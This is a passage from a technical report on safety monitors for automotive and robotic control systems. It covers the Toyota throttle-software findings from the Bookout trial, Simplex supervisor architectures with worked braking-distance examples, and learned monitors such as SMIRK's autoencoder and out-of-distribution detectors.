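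The investigators found a physical example of the first of the two necessary faults in the pedal sensors. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows on tin-plated surfaces, had connected the two sensor signals. If this short circuit was present when the car started with the pedal partly pressed, the computer recorded no fault. When the driver then pressed the pedal slowly, the engine responded in jumps and could reach full throttle, without the override that normally closes the throttle when the driver brakes. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked. Under ISO 26262, the whisker could count as a latent fault, because a second short circuit might have made the car accelerate by itself. NHTSA looked for this second fault in data from 188 cars with complaints and found no proof of it.

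The complaint statistics also provided little evidence of an electronic cause. NASA counted 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration among 426,911 complaints to NHTSA from 2000 to 2010, and 3,054 of those reports concerned Toyotas. Reports did not rise across Toyota's models when the company introduced the electronic throttle, but they rose with publicity. However, more than half of the reported events that NASA reviewed involved a wide throttle opening with no known cause.

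NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of these events, but added that a lack of proof did not vindicate the system. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer as saying the agency had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further and said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". That claim was stronger than NASA's evidence allowed, because NASA had not ruled out an electronic cause.

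### The Bookout trial

In 2007, a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither of Toyota's recalls covered the car. The case went to trial in October 2013, and two software experts testified for the plaintiffs. Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, had spent about 18 months on Toyota's source code with a team, whereas NASA's software study had lasted four months. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had not seen the source code and testified about the safety architecture.

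*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for the trial, describes the main processor's software as 24 tasks that take turns running. One of them, called Task X in the public documents, calculated the throttle command and recorded most of the fault codes. It also contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, including the fuel cut. Another task read the throttle command from memory and drove the motor.

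If Task X stopped, the motor task would keep using the last command it had found in memory, and the pedal and cruise control switches would have no effect. The fail-safe modes would stop along with Task X. According to Barr, one flipped bit in the operating system's data could stop a task, and a single corruption of memory could both stop Task X and change the throttle command.

Barr's table of test results lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog detected the death of one task, which ran every millisecond. The death of 15 tasks went undetected in at least one test. The deaths of the remaining tasks led to an engine stall or a fuel cut, in some cases only after the driver had moved a pedal. In one recorded test, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after Task X had died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

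The second processor could detect the death of Task X indirectly, by comparing the actual state of the brake pedal with the state the main processor reported, which was no longer updated once Task X had died. But this worked only when the brake pedal changed state. Koopman explains in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that a driver already pressing the brake might have to release it completely to trigger the protection, which few drivers would do in a car that was accelerating out of control.

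Toyota's lawyer suggested that the driver, Bookout, had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and noticed the mistake too late. According to Koopman's summary, Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. According to Koopman (2014), it still disputed that its throttle system was flawed. In 2012, it had settled a class action over the cars' lost value for $1.6 billion while denying the claims. In 2014, it accepted a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading consumers, but that case concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals.

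### How strong the case against the software was

NASA and Barr disagree on several facts about the same car.

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| **Error correction in the main processor's memory** | Present | Absent in the 2005 model |
| **What resets the watchdog** | The lowest-priority task | A hardware timer's interrupt routine |
| **A single memory error that could cause unintended acceleration** | None found | One flipped bit can kill Task X |
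| **Software of the second processor** | Not analysed, according to Barr | Reviewed |

Barr had more time than NASA and examined more of the software, so his account of the code is probably more reliable where the two differ. He says Toyota gave NASA wrong information about the memory. However, he worked for one side in a lawsuit, and outsiders cannot check his account because the code is confidential.

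The disagreement about the watchdog matters less than it seems, because even a watchdog reset by the lowest-priority task would not detect the death of most other tasks. It would detect an overloaded processor, since that task would no longer run. But as Koopman points out, a dead task reduces the load, which leaves more time for the task that resets the watchdog.

There is good evidence that the monitoring had this gap, since Barr's table draws on vehicle tests by Toyota's own expert as well as by the plaintiffs' side. The evidence that Task X ever stopped running in a car on the road is much weaker. Nobody identified the error that supposedly stopped it in Bookout's car, and Barr acknowledged that he could not name the specific defect with certainty. He argued that restarting the car would have erased the evidence, and that Task X had more likely than not stopped, which is the usual standard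 of proof in a US civil case. The plaintiffs also argued that 150 feet of skid marks indicated the throttle was open while the driver was braking.

A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine calls the theory of causation "disappointingly flawed" and not credible. Its author had expected compelling evidence that a software malfunction directly caused the crash, but found none. That criticism is fair about this particular crash, but the gap in the monitoring remains. The verdict cannot settle the technical question either, because a jury can find a defect more likely than not without anyone having reproduced it.

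Koopman estimates how often such faults might occur. He assumes 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip, and about 430,000 Camrys from one year's production, each driven for an hour a day. That gives about 31 dangerous faults a year. NASA puts reports of unintended acceleration from any cause at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or roughly four a year for the same number of cars. Reporting is voluntary, so the real number of incidents may be higher. Still, the comparison suggests that most of these faults either did not affect the throttle or triggered a protection that worked.

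The last protection was a human supervisor, the driver, using the brakes. In NHTSA's tests, a Camry without power assistance could still slow down adequately with the throttle open to 35 degrees if the driver pressed the brake with a force of 112 pounds (about 50 kg). Pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open uses up the power assistance, and Koopman cites NHTSA figures that drivers then need an average force of 175 pounds (79 kg) to hold the car. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed requiring that the brake pedal be able to override the accelerator in every car.

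### Sharing a processor, a memory or a task

Koopman explains the problem using the concept of a fault containment region, a part of the system whose faults cannot spread outside it. A fault can have any effect inside its region, including disabling the check meant to detect it, so a region cannot reliably supervise itself. Toyota's fail-safes were in the same region as the throttle calculation because they shared its task, processor and memory. According to Koopman, a brake override added to the 2010 Camry was put in the same task, so it would also have stopped working if Task X died.

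The pedal sensors had a similar weakness. The car had two, but both signals passed through one input block on the second processor's chip before they reached the main processor. Koopman calls this block a single point of failure because a fault there could corrupt both readings at once. NASA describes the same signal path and adds that the data link between the processors had no error checks. Koopman proposes connecting one pedal sensor to each processor and having the processors compare their readings.

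Sharing a processor can be acceptable, as it is for levels 1 and 2 of E-Gas. If level 1 stopped running with the throttle open, level 2 would still detect that the driver had released the pedal and that the torque was too high. If level 2 stopped as well, the processor could not confirm that level 2's steps had run, and the separate chip would cut the power. Toyota also had a separate chip, but Barr says its three throttle checks did not take account of what the driver wanted.

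Barr argues that a short addition to the second processor's software would have been enough. If the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing, the second processor could have restarted the main one. At speed, the restart would have caused only a brief drop in engine revolutions. He says the chip already had the signals and spare capacity for this, and that such a check would be consistent with E-Gas's recommendations for level 3.

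### Replacing level 2 with a learned monitor

Most of level 3 also applies to a learned monitor, because a neural network runs on a processor that can freeze, calculate wrongly or lose data. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the same question-and-answer method to check the processors of an automated vehicle. A higher layer can cut the power to the sensors, the networks and one of the controllers. A separate chip could also feed the model a stored recording, as in the start-up check for the scanner's monitor, but this would not test the model on new inputs.

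Level 2 is much harder to replace because its permissible torque follows from a specification, and no comparable specification exists for a pedestrian detector. Engineers decide how much torque each pedal position may produce at each engine speed, and a reviewer can check every value. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes this as the simplest kind of monitor, one based on how the function's output should depend on its input. It warns that for a function that uses AI, checking whether the output is in a plausible range may not be enough, and that more elaborate monitoring is itself harder to verify.

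A learned monitor could estimate the permissible torque from recordings of normal driving, but it would be a poor substitute for the existing formula. If it checked the engine every 40 milliseconds, or 90,000 times an hour, one false alarm per million checks would mean a false alarm every 11 hours of driving, and each could cut the engine's power on a motorway. Waiting for ten alarms in a row before cutting power would take about 400 milliseconds of a half-second deadline, and checks so close together would probably share the same error.

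Like the failure rates in ISO 13849-1, the ISO 26262 metrics count only hardware failures, not the errors a model makes when its hardware is working. ISO/PAS 8800 covers those errors. Using a learned monitor also makes it less attractive to split the integrity requirement, because the whole requirement would fall on that monitor instead of a small program that engineers can verify.

A learned monitor might be more useful alongside level 2, for faults that fixed limits miss. The pedal with the tin whisker produced signals that the computer could accept as valid, although the engine responded in jumps. A model trained on many drivers' pedal movements might recognise signals that a driver's foot would not produce, then warn the driver and limit the engine's power. Level 2 would keep its own connection to the throttle motor, so the car would still have conventional protection if the model missed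 the fault.

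## Simple supervisors over learned perception: the Simplex designs

The Simplex architecture lets unverified software drive only as long as a verified backup could still take over safely. This works for a car driven by a neural network because engineers can work out the speeds and positions from which a simple braking program could still stop the car. They don't have to specify the network's correct command in every situation, which they can't do the way they can specify the permissible torque for an engine.

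### Sha's Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". His *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items. A short check then shows whether the finished list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

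A command to a physical machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether turning the wheel by two degrees was correct. Sha's supervisor therefore checks where the command would lead. It rejects any command that could take the machine out of the region from which the backup can recover it, and allows all others without confirming that they are correct.

The Boeing 777 has a conventional version of this arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex, and its secondary controller is based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

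The performer can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the state of the aircraft and a recovery manoeuvre that would still work, not a model of the pilot.

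Simplex designs are also attractive for machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that they aim to limit what a learned controller may do, because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

### When the backup has to take over

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. A car that has not yet hit the wall may already be going too fast to stop, so the supervisor has to react at the last point where the car can still brake in time.

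Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the backup can only brake, at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the backup starts braking 24 metres from a wall, the car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

Switching at 25 metres would work only if the supervisor checked continuously and the brakes responded instantly. Suppose instead that it checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the learned controller may accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime. In the worst case, the car covers another 4.1 metres and reaches 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 26.5 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over at 30.6 metres. For a speed *v*, a total delay *T*, an acceleration *c* during the delay and a braking rate *a*,

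switching distance = *vT* + ½*cT*² + (*v* + *cT*)² ÷ 2*a*.

| Speed | Stopping distance without delay | Switching distance, dry road (8 m/s²) | Switching distance, wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 9.1 m | 16.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 30.6 m | 57.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 64.6 m | 123.1 m |

If the supervisor assumes a dry road but the road is wet, the car hits the wall at 14.6 m/s (about 52 km/h). Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Always assuming a wet road would be more cautious, but the backup would then take over about 26 metres too early on a dry one.

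The formula works because the example has only one distance and one speed. For more complicated machines, engineers often calculate a recoverable region in advance. This estimate can be much smaller than the true region, which is safe but causes false alarms. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the region limits how good the switching can be. Alternatively, the supervisor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before each decision, but this takes computing time and becomes less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

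### Perception Simplex: a second check for obstacles

The braking example assumes the supervisor has the correct distance to the wall. The formula is useless if that distance comes from a learned detector that has missed the wall.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle in its path (a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash barrier, respectively). In the fourth, it changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person. To catch such errors, the design adds a second obstacle detector that uses no machine learning.

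This detector can be simple because it does not have to identify anything. To avoid a collision, it needs only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Like the robot cell's scanner, its lidar measures distances with laser pulses, but it has dozens of beams stacked vertically. On a flat road, each higher beam lands farther away at about the same height, while on an obstacle, neighbouring beams land at about the same distance but at different heights. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points and registers an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

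Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it must detect. If *y* is an obstacle's height and *x* its distance, detection is certain when

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and how it is mounted. Distant obstacles have to be taller because the gaps between the beams widen with distance.

As the car drives, the supervisor compares the two detectors' results. It brakes if the geometric detector finds an obstacle that the learned one has missed and the car could hit that obstacle within the time it needs to stop. Otherwise, it leaves the learned software in control.

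The guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed. For the simulated car, with braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This speed corresponds to guaranteed detection at only about 21 metres, although the lidar's range in clear air is 100 metres. At 30 m/s, the car would need guaranteed detection at about 60 metres.

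The assumed delay is somewhat optimistic. In the team's measurements, the geometric detector and the comparison together took up to 48 milliseconds, not counting the wait for new data. Using that figure lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on real recordings from Waymo's vehicles. They randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes containing 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Software automatically matched 7,402 of these to the detector's output. The researchers checked the other 163 by hand and counted no misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and found that the detector had split one obstacle into two in the other ten. This is encouraging, but the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565.

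In 2,400 simulated runs, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. Some runs included deliberate failures of the learned detector. Below the speed limit, the supervised car did as well as an ideal car that braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions than the ideal car.

### Limits of the guarantee

Bad weather can remove most of the protection. Bansal and colleagues use an estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's range would fall to 10 metres and its safe speed to about 12 m/s (44 km/h). In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, and the guarantee would not hold at any speed because the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres from the sensor. The car also needs another way to measure visibility, or it will not slow down in time.

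Lidar has difficulty detecting some objects even in clear air. Extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces may not return a usable signal, and a thin sheet can be invisible when viewed edge-on. Detecting obstacles very close to the car requires additional sensors mounted lower down.

The proof covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. If a pedestrian steps into the road, braking will reduce the speed of a collision but may not prevent it. The guarantee would not have covered the fourth crash, in Tempe, Arizona, which helped motivate the design, because the pedestrian was crossing the road.

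The supervisor also reacts only to obstacles that the learned detector has missed. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the learned detector misses it, the supervisor brakes. Once the detector has found it, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. This can be the right outcome, since avoiding the deer might cause a worse collision with another vehicle. But the supervisor also does not intervene when the learned software detects an obstacle correctly and then makes a bad driving decision.

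The proof covers only the step that separates the ground from obstacles, not the later steps that group the points and filter out false detections. A filter could in principle remove a real obstacle.

### Letting the supervisor use the AI's lane detection

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. The learned software does detect lanes, but designers normally don't pass its outputs to a supervisor. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, explains that safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit the supervisor from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. If it did, an error in the learned software could disable the supervisor as well.

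As an exception, the new design lets the supervisor use the output of functions that are independent of the one it supervises. The design represents the software as a network of functions, with arrows showing how a fault in one could spread to another. If no path of arrows leads from lane detection to obstacle detection or back, the two are independent, and the supervisor may use the detected lanes when it checks obstacle detection.

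The supervisor may not use a function that feeds the learned obstacle detector, such as a program that prepares the sensor data, because a fault there could disable both detectors. It also may not use functions that depend on the learned detector, such as route planning, because using their output would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

Under these conditions, the original guarantee remains that if the learned obstacle detector fails but lane detection works, the supervisor still prevents the collision. When both fail, neither design offers a guarantee, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error alone endangers the car in 20% of cases, an uncorrected obstacle error does so in 90%, and a lane error misleads the supervisor half the time. By the paper's formulas, the chance of danger when both functions fail is then 20% with Perception Simplex,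 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a supervisor. The added risk is marginal, as the paper claims, only if lane errors rarely mislead the supervisor or rarely coincide with missed obstacles.

*Synergistic Simplex* justifies relying on lane detection by comparing it to the brakes, which also have to work for the car to be safe. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can test brakes against a specification, whereas the lane detection in the experiments comes from the same learned driving model as the obstacle detection. Both use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun, for example, might disturb both at once. The analysis assumes that the sensors work correctly.

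With the lane information, the supervisor brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those farther away. The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle, no other traffic and clear daylight. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned model's driving on an empty road and replayed its commands with an obstacle present. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times.

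| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle near lane: routes completed | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The car never hit the obstacle near the lane, so every emergency stop there was unnecessary. Lane information clearly reduced the number of these stops. But each run ended once emergency braking had stopped the car, so the experiment does not show whether the car could have continued afterwards. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety on their own, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 26%, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

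Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the supervisor back to the learned software. When the learned software proposes an unsafe action, the supervisor can return the constraint that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and request a new plan. If the new plan is safe, the car follows it; otherwise, the supervisor brakes. This preserves safety as long as the supervisor never approves an unsafe plan and a safe fallback always remains available. The new plan therefore has to arrive before the car reaches the switching point, and at 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres for every tenth of a second of planning.

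The driving model in CARLA could not accept such constraints, so the researchers tested this link in nuPlan, another simulator, with different planning software. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) that had an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before emergency braking became necessary. The researchers did not report results for the same planner without the link, so the link's contribution is hard to measure. They also have not tested both links together in one vehicle's software.

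### Separating the two programs on one computer

A verified supervisor is of little use if a fault in the learned software can stop it, as happened with Toyota's fail-safes when Task X stopped. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) meet these requirements with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux. The other runs the supervisor and the backup, and it alone controls the motors. The neural network can only send proposals to the second machine.

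The first test used an inverted pendulum, in which a motor moves an arm to keep a pole balanced at its end. The supervisor combines the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole into a single index. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover the pole. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the neural network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. This gap keeps control from switching back and forth. After a push, the network drove the pole towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

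The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle, including the neural network, took 3.976 milliseconds. That leaves almost no margin, but the supervisor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time, and the backup can replace a late one.

Like the supervisor in the braking example, this one should judge where the next command will take the pendulum as well as where it is now. Nesti and colleagues left that prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw a failure from leaving it out. When they varied the model's parameters by 5% in simulation, they also found no point on the region's edge from which the backup failed. This is good evidence for their pendulum, but not the guarantee that the full Simplex design would provide.

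The second test used a small rover that drove itself along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Its supervisor measured the distance to obstacles with lidar and divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outer zone and 1 m/s for one in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The supervisor slowed the rover several times, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

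The rover also shows how a simple supervisor can become complicated. The pendulum's supervisor ran on a small real-time operating system, but the rover's needed a reduced version of Linux and a large robotics package, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Engineers would have to assess all this software along with the supervisor. Both virtual machines also depend on the same chip and hypervisor, so a fault in either component could disable both machines. A separate monitoring chip, like the one in level 3 of E-Gas, would still be useful.

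### Too many interventions, or too few failures covered

A simple supervisor that reacts to anything suspicious can prevent more kinds of failure than one that reacts only to clear violations, but it also interrupts normal operation more often. Perception Simplex has, to some extent, both narrow coverage and unnecessary interruptions. It guarantees protection only against missed obstacles that are not approaching, and it still stopped the car on nine of ten trips past a harmless obstacle.

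Its designers reply that missed obstacles are the most common fault in the four fatal crashes they examined. Four crashes are weak evidence of how often each type of fault occurs, but failing to detect an obstacle is clearly among the most dangerous errors. The designers also plan to add other verifiable checks over time. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the idea to air taxis and combines checks on perception with checks on control. But each new check adds its own conditions and may cause more false alarms.

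Giving the supervisor more information is the response with the best experimental support. Lane detection raised the number of completed trips from one in ten to seven in ten, but it made the supervisor depend on part of the software it was meant to be independent of. The rover's designers instead accepted less protection at the sides, keeping the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. That was reasonable at the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, but it would be harder to defend for a faster vehicle.

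The objection is weaker where a few measurements describe the danger well. A pendulum's angles and speeds are enough to show whether the backup can still balance it. The same is true of an aircraft diving towards the ground, since few pilots would deliberately keep diving until the last possible moment. In traffic, however, cars routinely pass close to objects that would be dangerous only if the car or the object moved differently.

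None of the experiments measured how many times per hour a supervisor would intervene unnecessarily in ordinary driving. Perception Simplex caused some extra braking in a test without faults, but that test began at walking pace with a single obstacle in the next lane.

More precise geometry would still leave some unnecessary interventions, because distance alone does not show whether a person at the kerb is waiting for a bus or about to cross.

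## Learned monitors over learned perception: pedestrian braking and aircraft landing

A supervisor that judges whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross has to interpret camera images, which currently requires a trained model. Like the detector it checks, the supervisor can then fail in situations missing from its training examples. Researchers have built such pairs of models for cars and aircraft. In their tests, the supervisor caught some of the detector's errors but also rejected many correct results.

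### The SMIRK emergency brake

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built for a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* because researchers had no comparable open system to study. They warn against using it in a real car. SMIRK is meant for a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

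A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, an autoencoder, then examines the contents of the box. A few fixed rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes all these checks.

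The developers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result can be fatal, but the driver may still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

The autoencoder addresses only ghost braking. It can block the brakes but cannot apply them, and it never checks an image in which the detector found nobody. In this respect it works like the stop filter in the robot cell, although its purpose is safety.

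### How the autoencoder rejects an image

SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the picture inside the box to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because it learned from pictures of pedestrians, it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. The software measures the difference as the reconstruction error. If *x*ᵢ is the value of a pixel in the original, *y*ᵢ its value in the rebuilt picture and *n* the number of pixel values, then

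reconstruction error = [(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²] ÷ *n*.

SMIRK rejects the detection if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 6% of the brightness range.

The developers chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images in their validation data roughly matched the number of actual outliers, which were pictures of cylinders. The threshold therefore depends on how many cylinder pictures they included, not on a judgement about how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable to prevent one ghost stop.

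The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road made too little difference to the total error. The team then switched to the contents of the detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. At close range, the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped too much, so SMIRK ignores the autoencoder for objects less than 10 metres away, a distance the car covers in half a second at 70 km/h.

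Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, SMIRK therefore does not correct the mistake in later images.

### SMIRK's requirements and test results

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The developers trained the networks on three of the figures and used the cylinder as an example of a non-pedestrian. Engineers who had not worked on the networks then tested them on figures and shapes that the developers had held back: a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

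| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK could not meet the limit on false detections without the autoencoder, which rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. But within 80 metres, the autoencoder also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. It removed 2,762 correct detections and 307 false ones, a ratio of about nine to one.

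Most of the lost detections were of one figure, the construction worker, who was the only adult man in this test. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and the detector with the autoencoder missed him in 2,600, which accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car. Road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road, so this is a serious weakness even though SMIRK met its requirement.

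The nine-to-one ratio would probably be better on a real road. About 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian, but most objects that a car's radar detects are not people, so the autoencoder would have more false detections to remove.

The team also tested the complete system in the simulator, with 25 pedestrian scenarios and 13 in which a geometric shape crossed the road, then repeated them with speeds and distances changed by up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. It prevented a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and SMIRK barely reduced the speed. In the second, the pedestrian was 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. Even if all 50 pedestrian runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that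 the braking rate is at least about 94%.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulated landscape contained only scripted objects, so the networks never encountered the animals, signs and shadows of a real road. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results. The team also did not examine how the safety argument would change in a car with other driver-assistance systems.

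*PCICF* (2025) fills one gap in SMIRK's dataset by extending it from single pedestrians to groups of up to three. Other researchers have questioned the design, asking how a car should react to an unfamiliar image and whether the monitor should be looking for unfamiliar images.

### Braking when the image is unusual

The opposite reaction is to brake whenever the monitor finds the image unusual. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied a design in which either network can trigger the brakes. The car then misses fewer hazards but brakes needlessly more often, whereas SMIRK's autoencoder has the reverse effect. To compare the two kinds of error, they calculate

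risk = P(missed braking) × severity + P(needless braking) × severity,

with a separate severity for each.

Their model also includes computing time, because the two networks share a processor. A larger monitor may be more accurate, but it can make the detector miss its deadline, and the system discards late results. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore adjusted both networks together, for example by changing the size of the images they process. Their best design reduced the risk calculated by their model by 42.3% compared with the detector alone, with the same average processor use.

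That figure depends on the assumption that, when both networks finish on time, the monitor's alarms are independent of the detector's errors. Then a monitor that flags 10% of images also flags 10% of the images in which the detector misses a hazard, and the car would do just as well by braking at random on 10% of images. A monitor is worth its computing time only if it raises alarms more often when the detector is wrong than when it is right.

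### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many learned monitors perform out-of-distribution detection, flagging inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is only a substitute for finding the inputs on which the performer is wrong. A model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly, as SMIRK's detector did with the construction worker, and can fail on an input that looks like thousands of its training examples.

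The following invented counts for 1,000 images show the difference.

| Invented example | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Unusual image** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A monitor that recognised unusual images perfectly would score 100% at finding them but still miss 30 of the 70 errors. It would reject 100 images, of which 40 had errors and 60 had correct outputs.

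It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as "unusual". Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the moderately brightened photographs and 37.9% of the brightest. If a monitor rejected all the moderately brightened photographs, about four out of five rejections would be unnecessary.

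In their main experiment, the researchers tested two network designs on 27 sets of unusual images and used the known labels to simulate a monitor that detects unusual images perfectly. The easiest sets for this monitor showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, so the network's answer was always wrong. Even on those sets, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the researchers had altered the images or designed them to deceive the network.

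The share of errors missed could be much higher in service, where unusual inputs are rarer. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unusual one. If half the images are unusual, a perfect detector of unusual images misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unusual, the detector misses about 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the task. The monitor with the best published score for detecting unusual images might therefore not be the best at catching errors.

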